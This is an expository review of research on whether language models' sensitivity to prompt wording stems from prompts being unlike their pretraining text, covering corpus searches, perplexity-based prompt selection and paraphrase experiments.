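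In one example, the model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". The top-ranked passage was about a professor in California who shares only Shumye's first name. The model may well have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name. A search for documents about Shumye's death would have missed whatever text the model learned from.

The extra training step is an imperfect guide to what happened in pretraining, since a model that learned a fact early has little left to gain from more training on it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a stricter check on much smaller models. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences relevant to a particular fact or grammatical pattern. This let them verify that the model had learned the fact or pattern from those sentences before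 testing whether gradient methods would find them. The methods found relevant text on average, but for facts, only 19% of the ten most supportive sentences mentioned both entities. Many named just one, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23."

These results make any count of task examples in the pretraining text harder to interpret. A search for text that a person would recognise as the task can miss looser matches that the model learned from and include close matches that helped it little.

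### Searching everything a model was trained on

Most of these searches covered one corpus of moderate size. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all of a model's training data for text in its output. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that is 4.6 trillion tokens. An index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds. The tool keeps long spans of uncommon words and displays documents that contain them verbatim. In one case, it found a calculation step from a correct competition-maths answer, word for word, in the data from the model's later training. Liu, Blanton and colleagues caution against reading such matches as causes.

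Searches that match grammatical form also find high overlap. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) found that 75% of the recurring grammatical patterns in OLMo's output also appeared in its pretraining data, where they tended to be among the most frequent patterns. But any fluent English sentence will share grammar with a large corpus, and the study measured the model's output, not how well it handles unfamiliar prompts.

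Verbatim search misses text that sets the same task in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for such "semantic duplicates". They converted a 1% sample of the pretraining text, plus all of the later training data, into vectors that represent meaning, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test problem, they retrieved the closest items and had another language model judge whether learning to solve each item would be enough to solve the problem.

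Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. Duplicates of MBPP problems appeared in both the pretraining sample and the later data. Standard filters, which mostly compare strings of words or characters, each caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates. A count based on exact wording can therefore make a common task look absent. This is relevant to Chen and colleagues' claim that text like their TREC prompt is rare even in paraphrase. However, writing short programs is a very different task from TREC, and web corpora now contain far more short programs than RoBERTa's did.

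Few of these studies count how often the prompt's own wording appears in pretraining text. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) does so for three ways of prompting a model to solve applied maths problems. In DCLM, a curated web corpus, phrases from a prompt to start with equations occurred 3.79 times as often as phrases from a "step by step" prompt and 121 times as often as instructions to write code. The equation-first prompt also improved results. However, the list of equation-first phrases included LaTeX environments, the markup for typeset formulas, which any maths paper contains whether or not it resembles the prompt. The correlation also rests on only three data points, one for each prompting method, and the paper describes its evidence as correlational.

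### From presence to cause

Wang and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the model and the questions the same. They had GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite the task instruction, once to maximise and once to minimise the average count of its phrases in the corpus, and gave it that average after each attempt. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters scored 17% zero-shot with the common wording and 9% with the rare one. OLMo 7B scored 36.4% and 29.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rare wording was ahead by 0.1 to 0.6 points, but the base models got only about 3% right, so this is probably noise. The TriviaQA result favours the mismatch hypothesis, but it comes from a single pair of wordings, which may differ in clarity as well as frequency.

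Spiesberger and colleagues further trained Olmo 3 Instruct on paraphrased or regenerated versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test with no duplicates in the data they searched. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86–88%, and it rose just as much on the half they had not duplicated. Training on the corpus items closest to MuSR in meaning, none of which were duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Text that posed the same kind of problem therefore helped much more than text on a similar subject. Some of the gain may come from the worked solutions, which a stronger model had written. An instruction-tuned model in a short training run also may not behave like a base model in pretraining.

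A corpus search can refute the claim that a task is missing from the pretraining text, and for sentiment and short programs it largely does. It can't show that the text causes the model's success, because common material is often easier and the model may have learned the same thing from passages nobody counted. Testing this directly means removing the text and training again, which researchers have done mainly for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise that work as showing that removing or anonymising mentions of the entities suppresses learning of the fact. However, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2026) removed the passages where two entities appear together and found that these passages do not fully explain which facts a model learns.

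## Perplexity as a measure of how familiar a prompt is

Exact wordings are too rare in training text for a simple count to measure how familiar a prompt is. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data, about 180 billion tokens, for their 108 AG News prompts and found only nine verbatim. The prompts were ordinary questions such as "What category does this article fall into?", so one with no exact match could still resemble much of the text. The researchers instead used perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens. A prompt that resembles the training text can therefore have low perplexity even if it never appears there verbatim.

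Low perplexity predicts higher accuracy for some tasks and models, but for others it has no relationship with accuracy or predicts lower accuracy. Perplexity also depends on several things besides familiarity, so even the positive results are hard to interpret.

### About a hundred wordings per task

Gonen and colleagues began with 4 to 13 handwritten prompts for each of nine tasks. GPT-3 paraphrased them, and a translation model translated the results into other languages and back into English, producing 94 to 178 prompts per task. In the seven classification tasks, the input came first, followed by the question and a list of possible answers. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the perplexity of the whole text, without the correct answer, over 1,000 inputs. They compared this average with accuracy on those inputs, using three sizes of OPT and the multilingual model Bloom.

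They also proposed SPELL, a selection method that ranks the prompts by perplexity and keeps the few with the lowest. In the table, a negative correlation means prompts with lower perplexity were more accurate. The gain is the average accuracy of SPELL's three prompts minus that of the handwritten ones, in percentage points.

| Task | OPT 175B: correlation | OPT 175B: gain | Bloom: correlation | Bloom: gain |
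|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | −0.77 | +6.5 | −0.44 | −12.5 |
| DBPedia | −0.51 | −5.7 | −0.35 | +1.0 |
| Emotion in messages | −0.30 | −1.1 | −0.48 | +3.6 |
| Newspop (news topics) | −0.20 | +10.2 | −0.59 | +10.0 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.04 | +3.1 | −0.25 | +3.6 |
| IMDB | +0.14 | +1.4 | −0.08 | +2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | +0.18 | −2.3 | −0.20 | +7.8 |
| Average gain | | +1.8 | | +2.3 |

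With OPT 175B, AG News showed a strong correlation of −0.77, which means that perplexity accounts for about 59% of the variation in accuracy between prompts. For single-word translation, perplexity was compared with the log probability of the right answer, and the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.48 in all nine languages tested on this model. On IMDB and offensive tweets, the correlations were positive. Both are weak in the table, but on IMDB the correlation between perplexity and the log probability of the right answer was +0.35, which is unlikely to be chance.

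The gains from SPELL are small, and much of the average gain comes from Newspop. Without it, the average gain is less than half a point with OPT and about one point with Bloom. A good correlation also didn't guarantee a gain. With Bloom on AG News, SPELL's prompts averaged 51.0%, about the same as the whole pool of paraphrases (50.3%), while the four handwritten prompts averaged 63.5%.

The prompt counts also overstate how many prompts are independent. All 108 AG News prompts derive from four questions, and the five with the lowest perplexity on OPT 175B all ask which section of a newspaper would carry the article. If OPT does well on that question for some reason other than low perplexity, its near-copies will still count as evidence for the perplexity hypothesis, because the significance tests treat each paraphrase as a separate trial.

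Perplexity also can't explain why different models do best with different prompts. On average across the classification tasks, OPT 175B and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones.

### Choosing a template for each input

SPELL picks prompts for a whole task, whereas Perplection, which Lu and colleagues developed for masked-word models, picks a template for each input. For example, the review "Such a bad movie!" might have two candidate templates to go in front of it, "[very/not] pleased." and "[very/not] good."

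1. Fill in both label words. The first template gives "Very pleased. Such a bad movie!" and "Not pleased. Such a bad movie!"
2. Average the perplexities of the two texts. Suppose they are 26 and 22, so the template scores 24, and suppose the other template scores 39 (the numbers are invented).
3. Keep the template with the lower score and put the gap back: "[gap] pleased. Such a bad movie!"
4. Compare the probabilities of "very" and "not" in the gap. If "not" is higher, the prediction is negative.

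The method needs no labelled examples, since it scores each template with both possible answers filled in.

In a pilot study on Chinese reviews, Lu and colleagues compared four templates. The table shows perplexity and accuracy on shopping reviews and on WAIMAI, a set of takeaway reviews.

| Template | Shopping: perplexity | Shopping: accuracy | WAIMAI: perplexity | WAIMAI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
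| [very/not] pleased | 14.07 | 73.12% | 16.44 | 67.80% |
| [extremely/less] pleased | 16.88 | 67.49% | 19.68 | 69.72% |
| [very/not] good | 18.45 | 55.68% | 23.34 | 53.15% |
| [yellow/green] black | 28.56 | 50.49% | 36.07 | 48.49% |

On shopping reviews, templates with lower perplexity were always more accurate. Accuracy fell by 17 points from the "pleased" template to the "good" template even though the label words stayed the same, which makes this drop more informative than the failure of the nonsense template. On WAIMAI, however, the template with the lowest perplexity was only the second most accurate, and four templates are too few to establish much.

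The main experiments compared Perplection with choosing a template at random for each input. With handwritten templates and RoBERTa, Perplection scored higher on all eight Chinese test sets, by 5.0 to 12.6 points. With BERT, it scored higher on seven and 4.2 points lower on CSLDCP, where the task is to identify the subject of scientific papers. With automatically generated templates, it scored lower in five of the 16 comparisons, by up to 3.4 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that those templates were too similar for perplexity to distinguish them. On three English test sets, the average gain was only 1.6 points with BERT and 1.7 with RoBERTa, and there was a small loss on SST-2.

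Random choice is a weak baseline if some of the templates are bad. Across four of the sentiment datasets, Perplection with RoBERTa picked the best template about 10% of the time and the second best about 60%. It almost never picked the two templates that barely worked. Perplexity therefore seems more useful for rejecting poor templates than for finding the best one.

### What else changes perplexity

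Suppose an input $x$ of $n$ tokens comes first and a template $t$ of $m$ tokens follows. The logarithm of the perplexity of the whole text is then

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x,t) = -\frac{\log p(x) + \log p(t \mid x)}{n+m}$$

Only $p(t \mid x)$, the probability of the template after the input, measures how much the model expects the template. If the input is fixed and all the templates have the same length, ranking them by perplexity is the same as ranking them by $p(t \mid x)$. Otherwise, differences in length or input can change the ranking.

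The length of a question affects perplexity because a question is usually more predictable than the text it follows. Take an input of 10 tokens with an average loss of 4 nats each, and a question of 6 tokens with an average loss of 2. The perplexity is exp(52/16), or about 25.8. A question of 12 tokens with the same average loss lowers it to exp(64/22), or about 18.3. This may have affected CoLA, where the inputs are single sentences. The five prompts with the lowest perplexity have 10 to 13 words, while the five with the highest have only 5 to 7, though nothing about them looks unfamiliar (one is "Is this example correct English?"). Gonen and colleagues checked whether length alone predicted performance and found only weak correlations, almost none of them significant. Length therefore probably didn't produce their strong results, but it still makes perplexity a noisier measure of familiarity.

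Repetition can lower perplexity even when the text makes no sense. Lu and colleagues put a long string of nonsense in front of a short, sensible Chinese sentence, and the perplexity fell from 17.21 to 5.85. They attribute the drop to the length, but the nonsense also nearly repeats itself, so a model with access to the text on both sides of a gap can copy most of the words. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a few texts generated by language models. A continuation consisting of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

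A prompt may be very familiar to a model but wrong for the task. "What do you think of the movie?" is among the five IMDB prompts with the lowest perplexity on OPT 175B, but it is about the model's opinion instead of the reviewer's. For emotion classification, the lowest-perplexity prompt is "How do you feel when you hear this message?", although the task is to name the writer's emotion. Gonen and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to reasonable prompts related to the task, but perplexity does not measure whether a prompt meets that condition.

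Punctuation explains part of the word-translation result. Prompts that put the words in quotation marks, such as 'The word for "dog" in French is "', had both lower perplexity and better results. Among these prompts, the correlations were weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38. The opening quotation mark may help by showing that the answer should be a single word.

Comparisons between datasets are the least reliable, because the input changes too. Lu and colleagues cite as support for their hypothesis that the perplexity of "[very/not] pleased" falls from 24.61 on film reviews to 14.07 on shopping reviews, while accuracy rises from 57.12% to 73.12%. The template is the same for both, so the difference must come from the reviews. Shopping reviews may be more predictable and also have clearer verdicts, in which case accuracy could rise even if familiarity had no effect.

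### Adding the difficulty of the task

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *FAMICOM*, argue that familiarity can't predict performance across tasks unless the measure also includes how hard the task is. A question about a well-known philosopher may need only one remembered fact, while an equally familiar question about similar films requires several comparisons. They combine the two factors as

$$\mathrm{FAMICOM} = f^{a}\,c^{-b}$$

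where $f$ is familiarity, $c$ is complexity, and both exponents were 1 after tuning. Complexity is the model's own estimate of how many steps the question takes, with handwritten examples to guide it. If two prompts both have a familiarity of 0.6 but one needs two steps and the other six, they score 0.3 and 0.1.

The test used questions from 28 multiple-choice tasks, reduced each question to two options, and put three worked examples from other tasks before it. On Mistral-7B, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.43 for familiarity alone, 0.70 for complexity alone, and 0.85 for the two combined.

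Li and colleagues scored familiarity by how similar the model's vectors were for the 20 most surprising tokens in each prompt, so these figures don't show how well perplexity performs. The test also used worked examples, so it wasn't zero-shot. It included about 100,000 pairings of questions and examples, but the reported p-values fit only a few dozen data points. The correlations were therefore presumably calculated from averages of grouped pairings. Such correlations tend to be higher than correlations between individual answers.

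The argument about difficulty still holds for comparisons between tasks. It matters much less when choosing between wordings of one task, because the inputs are the same and their difficulty hardly changes. Li and colleagues also tried prompt selection on five of the tasks that Gonen and colleagues had used. Compared with an expert's original prompt, SPELL raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points, and FAMICOM raised it by 4.6. Most of SPELL's gain came from AG News, where accuracy rose from 67.7% to 78.0%. SPELL again did worse on offensive tweets.

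### Retests with other prompts and newer models

*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) challenges the hypothesis most directly. The researchers wrote 550 prompts in matched sets that differ in one respect, such as tense, mood or a synonym, and tested five models zero-shot on six datasets. Of the 30 rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy, 15 were statistically significant, six with the sign the hypothesis predicts and nine with the opposite sign. The values ranged from −0.59 to +0.49.

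Both studies tested OPT 1.3B and OPT 30B on IMDB. Gonen and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.22 for each model, while Leidinger and colleagues found −0.06 for the smaller one and −0.37 for the larger. The two studies used different questions, and Leidinger and colleagues had the models answer "yes" or "no". The relationship evidently depends on the choice of prompts and answer words. The matched prompts may be so similar that their perplexities hardly differ, which would hide a real effect, but someone choosing between a few sensible wordings would also be comparing prompts with similar perplexities.

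Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared several ways of choosing a prompt without labels on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. Choosing the prompt with the lowest perplexity was not the best method on any dataset, and on average it did no better than the mean of all the prompts. They suggest this may be because their prompt formats were more varied, with the input able to appear anywhere in the prompt. Template text that comes before the input changes the input's probability, so perplexity no longer isolates how expected the template is. A method that favours prompts whose predictions spread evenly over the classes reached 87.8% of the best prompt's score. This method has an advantage on test sets with classes of equal size, but it also rejects prompts that lead the model to give every input the same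 answer, which perplexity can't do.

Two studies used newer models but compared different maths problems instead of different wordings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models solved each problem in 16 attempts. The rank correlation between this solve rate and the problem's perplexity was between −0.17 and −0.23. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a related measure, the model's average uncertainty about each next token of the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.07 across three sets of maths problems. Both correlations are weak, and any real relationship could come from harder problems having more unusual text.

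Rewriting a prompt and measuring the change in performance is a better test. *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) combines a paraphrasing model with the model that will do the task, so that the rewritten prompt keeps its meaning but has a lower perplexity. This improved zero-shot performance on a wide range of tasks, but the rewritten prompts may also have been clearer, so familiarity may not explain all of the improvement.

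The experiment in *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) has the same difficulty. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school maths problems in common and in rare words, and kept a pair only if three annotators agreed the meaning was unchanged. They ranked the versions by average word frequency instead of perplexity. With common words, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 71.5% on DeepSeek-V3 and from 80.5% to 88.8% on Llama-3.3-70B. On commonsense questions the gain was only about two points.

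*Adam's Law* instructed GPT-4o-mini to use "more common, simpler words" in one version and "less common, more complex words" in the other. The rare versions were two school grades harder to read by a standard readability formula, so the experiment can't separate the effect of word frequency from that of simplicity. The paper also reports that every problem a model solved in rare words was solved in common words too. This is surprising, because small changes of wording often make a model lose some correct answers and gain others.

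## Rewording the prompt while the task stays the same

To measure prompt sensitivity, researchers keep the inputs and correct answers fixed, vary only the wording or layout, and record how much accuracy changes. It often changes a lot, so the models don't treat equivalent prompts alike. Most of these experiments don't measure whether the worse prompts fail because they are unlike the pretraining text, though people often cite the results as a sign that models handle unfamiliar text badly.

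### Changing only the layout

Capitals and punctuation are the cleanest things to vary, because they rarely change what a prompt means. The earlier film review could appear in any of these formats:

- `Review: It's a charming journey. Sentiment:`
- `REVIEW: It's a charming journey. SENTIMENT:`
- `Review - It's a charming journey. Sentiment -`

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that generates variants like these. It changes capitals, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, but leaves the words alone. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with the same solved examples in the same order each time. If $\mathrm{acc}(p_i)$ is the accuracy with format $p_i$, the spread is

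$$\max_i \mathrm{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \mathrm{acc}(p_i)$$

The spread across prompt formats reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across models and settings was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

The spread depends only on the best and worst results, so it grows with the number of formats and with measurement noise. Doubling the formats from ten to twenty would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. With 1,000 test questions and a true accuracy of 50%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best and worst of ten independent measurements would then differ by about 5 points, even if the true accuracy were the same for all ten. Chance probably contributed less than that here because the formats shared their test questions, but it may still explain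 part of the median spread of 7.5 points, though not a spread of 76 points.

One of the largest effects came from deleting two colons. LLaMA-2-7B was given one solved example and had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. It got 4.3% right when the headings were "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% when they were "passage" and "answer". Random guessing would get 25%, so the first score is far below chance. That could happen if the model put nearly every passage in the same, rare class.

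The direction of such effects is hard to predict. Changing the headings from capitals to lower case raised accuracy by 10 points on one task, while changing them to capitals raised it by 7 on another. Sclar and colleagues also made chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. If every edit added or subtracted a fixed amount of accuracy, accuracy would rise or fall steadily along about half the chains. It did so in only about a third, which is what a random ordering would give. Noise probably explains some of this, because they used only 250 questions per format and many edits had small effects.

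These experiments used one or five solved examples, so they don't measure zero-shot performance. But they show that punctuation can still affect a model's output even when the prompt includes examples.

### Paraphrases that change which model wins

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and people discarded the incorrect ones, leaving well over a hundred per task. The main tests covered 16 instruction-tuned models on 39 tasks. The study did not cover few-shot prompting, although the prompts for one group of hard tasks included an example of the answer format.

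On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another. These are the worst pairs among thousands, however. Mizrahi and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

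Paraphrases could have leaked into the models' training data, which would favour some wordings over others. To check this, Mizrahi and colleagues also tried paraphrases that other researchers wrote by hand after the models were trained, and the rankings were still unstable.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 3% when asked "What is the word that rhymes with" a given word, followed by two choices. Changing "the word" to "a word" raised its score to 78%. Guessing between the choices would give 50%, so at 3% the model was either choosing the wrong word almost every time or, more likely, giving answers that the scoring script rejected. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues more broadly that rigid scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity.

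### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

If models treated prompts as instructions, they should do badly when a prompt describes the wrong task. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on RTE, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. They wrote more than 30 templates, some of which described the task correctly, some of which described a different task, and some of which put an irrelevant sentence between the two.

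In the zero-shot setting, the base models, including GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored only slightly above chance, so their results are weak evidence about the templates. The results from T0, a family of models instruction-tuned on other tasks, are more informative. The smallest T0 model did as well with misleading templates as with proper ones.

T0++, which had the broadest training, did distinguish between the groups of templates on average, but some bad templates still worked very well. It scored 78% both when the phrase between the sentences was "Is that grammatically correct?" and when it was "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would say yes every time and score 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the template had a remark about how annoying inflections are instead of a question.

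The grammar result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was following the instruction. It fits the mismatch hypothesis better, because "Is that grammatically correct?" is an ordinary phrase that must be common in web text. The remark about inflections is harder to explain. Few documents put a complaint about English grammar between a statement and its consequence, yet the remark lowered performance by only 6 points compared with a proper question. Perhaps T0++ had learned from its instruction tuning that two texts followed by a choice of "yes" or "no" usually call for a comparison. If so, a rough resemblance to the tuning data mattered more than the template's familiarity or meaning.

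Webson and Pavlick also trained models on small numbers of labelled examples. With 32 examples, swapping the label words "yes" and "no" changed the median accuracy of ALBERT, a masked-word model, by 22.2 points, far more than the difference between the groups of templates.

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, went further and searched for irrelevant prompts that work well. The search proceeds as follows:

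1. Qwen3.5-27B writes 24 prompts about matters such as tone, ritual or persona, without mentioning the task.
2. A filter removes any prompt with forbidden words, such as "calculate" for a maths test.
3. The model under test tries the remaining prompts on labelled examples.
4. Qwen3.5-27B rewrites the best five into 24 new ones, and the process repeats for three rounds.
5. A separate set of labelled examples decides which prompt wins.

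On seven reasoning and question-answering tests, the winning irrelevant prompts gave Qwen3.5-27B an average of 73.2%. The best of seven standard prompting methods averaged 60.1%, and PromptWizard, which tunes a relevant prompt to each test, averaged 68.0%. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a point of the best alternative. Irrelevant prompts about being first also made models choose option A more often than the direct command "Always pick the first answer" did.

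The improvement on the largest model may come partly from weak baselines. Under the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on GSM8K, which seems too low for a current model on school maths. The irrelevant prompts still included an instruction to answer the question directly, so they may have helped by making answers shorter or putting them in the expected form. The search also used labels, so the prompts are zero-shot only in the sense that they contain no examples.

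A prompt can work without being relevant to the task. This doesn't refute the mismatch hypothesis, because Batorski and colleagues selected prompts for accuracy, and a persona prompt might resemble a lot of web text.

### Comparing paraphrases with the closest training text

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, checked familiarity directly. They took 120 tasks with 200 examples each and rewrote every task's instruction in 26 ways, each with one kind of linguistic change, such as a different word or sentence structure. Including the original instruction, each task had 27 prompts. They ran five chat models on every prompt and example, for 3.24 million combinations of prompt, example and model.

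They then searched FineWeb, a web corpus of 350 billion tokens, for the passage closest to each prompt. The search used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. For an original prompt $O$ and a paraphrase $P$, with closest passages $T_O$ and $T_P$, they calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{train}} = R(P, T_P) - R(O, T_O)$$

where $R$ is ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the original scores 0.40 against its closest passage and the paraphrase scores 0.46. Then $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ is 0.06, and the paraphrase is slightly closer to the corpus.

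Most of the best-performing paraphrases, those with task scores above 0.8, were no closer to the corpus than the original prompts. Some paraphrases closer to the corpus did well, but Wahle and colleagues found no evidence that closeness to training text explained the better results. They also found no significant correlation between performance and changes in prompt length or vocabulary.

This is evidence against a simple version of the mismatch hypothesis, but the test was fairly weak. FineWeb was a stand-in for the models' actual training data. The closest match was usually distant, with a score below 0.5, and one passage doesn't show how common a kind of phrasing is. A prompt with a thousand loosely similar passages in the corpus could be more familiar to a model than a prompt with a single near-copy. The models were also instruction-tuned, and each prompt included three to six solved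 examples. Both could hide an effect that exists in base models at zero-shot.

Some of the paraphrases changed more than style. In one successful case, "Determine how people feel about this text" became "Determine whether the sentiment expressed is positive, negative, or neutral". The second version lists the permitted answers, which could improve a model's performance even if both sentences are equally similar to its pretraining text.

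There is better evidence that familiarity with the instruction-tuning data matters. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) found that models did better on instructions from their training than on paraphrases that people had written. But models learn those instructions together with correct answers, which is different from training on similar wording in raw pretraining text.

### Instruction-tuned and deployed models

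Recent studies disagree about whether instruction tuning makes models less sensitive to rewording, partly because they measure different things. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models, the newest from the Qwen3 family. Their metric measures how a model combines the words of a question, even when its answer stays the same.

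They mask different subsets of the words and record $v$, the log odds of the correct answer, for each. The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is the part of the score that appears only when all of those words are present:

$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(x_{S'})$$

Here $x_{S'}$ is the input with only the words in $S'$ visible. For two words, the effect is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If those scores are 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the effect is 1.2. If the same pair has an effect of 0.4 under another template, the difference and the average size are both 0.8, so the relative change is 1. Qin and colleagues rescale the effects, then average this relative change over the larger effects. The result lies between 0, if nothing changes, and 2, if every effect reverses its sign.

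Instruction-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive to prompt changes than their base versions, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series. Adding solved examples also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the largest drop came between zero examples and one. The main test changed only capitalization, separators and similar details, but paraphrasing open-ended questions produced the same pattern.

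None of the 50 models was stable by this measure. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the lowest score, 1.27, which is equivalent to every effect changing by a factor of about 4.5. But much of this instability doesn't change the model's answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60–80% of the larger effects reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. The metric correlates with how often answers change, but it isn't an error rate.

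The drop from zero examples to one has several possible explanations. The example may show the model what the task is or what form the answer should take. It also makes the template less surprising, because the model has just read it once. The drop is therefore consistent with both the mismatch hypothesis and the view that zero-shot prompts are mostly ambiguous.

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that models were still considerably sensitive to the prompt's wording and structure after instruction tuning. They trained four base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. They varied the wording and structure of the templates and scored outputs against the expected answer with ROUGE-L. Training on several wordings helped somewhat, but the gap between the best and worst templates was still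 40–57% of performance with every method they tried.

These results can be reconciled with Qin and colleagues' findings. Before tuning, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.051 on ROUGE-L, because it largely failed to follow the prompt format. After ordinary instruction tuning it averaged 0.479, with a gap of 0.419 between templates. A model that fails with nearly every template can't show a large gap between them, so tuning can widen the gap in scores even while it makes the internal effects steadier. Sadrieh and Štefánik's tuned models were also trained much less thoroughly than the developers' own chat models in the other study. Some of their templates expected different answer words, so not all of the gap comes from the wording of the question.

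Model size had a mixed effect on sensitivity in their tests. Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive than the 1B model, but the two Qwen3 models had similar gaps, of 0.31 and 0.34, despite a thirteenfold difference in size. Wahle and colleagues also found that Command R+, the largest of their five models, was the most sensitive. Greater size therefore seems to reduce sensitivity within some model families, but not to predict it reliably across families.

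How consistently a model answers also depends on the kind of edit. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) measured how often instruction-tuned Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models gave their most common answer across variants of a question. For questions with a correct answer, consistency was 0.94 under paraphrase, 0.87 under format changes, 0.83 when the option labels changed and 0.49 when the option order changed.

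The last figure is doubtful. Average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy, because a question's most common answer is at least as frequent as its correct answer. A consistency of 0.49 would therefore mean that the models got fewer than half of the reordered questions right, which is surprisingly poor for these tests. The comparison may have tracked the option letters instead of the options themselves. The other three figures don't have this problem and suggest that ordinary rewording seldom changes a tuned model's answer to a factual multiple-choice question.

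In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a deployed model, Alibaba's Qwen-plus, on 12,000 instructions and ten variants of each written by another model, for a total of 132,000 prompts. An AI judge scored the responses out of 100. Instructions with higher average scores had scores that varied less across their 11 versions, and this spread accounted for about 70% of the variation in the averages.

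Part of that relationship is automatic. If ten responses score 90 and an eleventh scores 30, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 17. Many of the variants also did more than reword the prompt, adding typing errors, ambiguity or unrelated background. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* therefore shows that a modern deployed model's performance still varies with its input, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

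Evidence from other recent work is weaker. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to attend to first in a scenario and found no statistically reliable shift in four models. The questions measured preference rather than accuracy, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that prompt sensitivity largely remains after instruction tuning, and cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that persist, but it relies on published documents and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

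The accuracy tests that name their models mostly used small or medium-sized open models, up to the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. They are weak evidence about the strongest models released in late 2026, whose accuracy may change much less when a prompt is reworded.

### Same pretraining text, opposite reactions

Models with the same pretraining text often do badly on different prompts, which suggests that unfamiliar wording is not the main cause of their sensitivity to wording. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "excludes" to "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter", accuracy fell by an average of 28 points in Flan-T5-large and rose by an average of 46 points in Flan-T5-XL. These are two sizes of one model, with the same pretraining corpus and instruction-tuning data, so "lacks" was equally common in the text both were trained on.

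Sclar and colleagues found something similar in LLaMA-2, whose developers trained all sizes on the same text. When the 13B or 70B model beat the other by at least 2 points in one prompt format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points in a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant.

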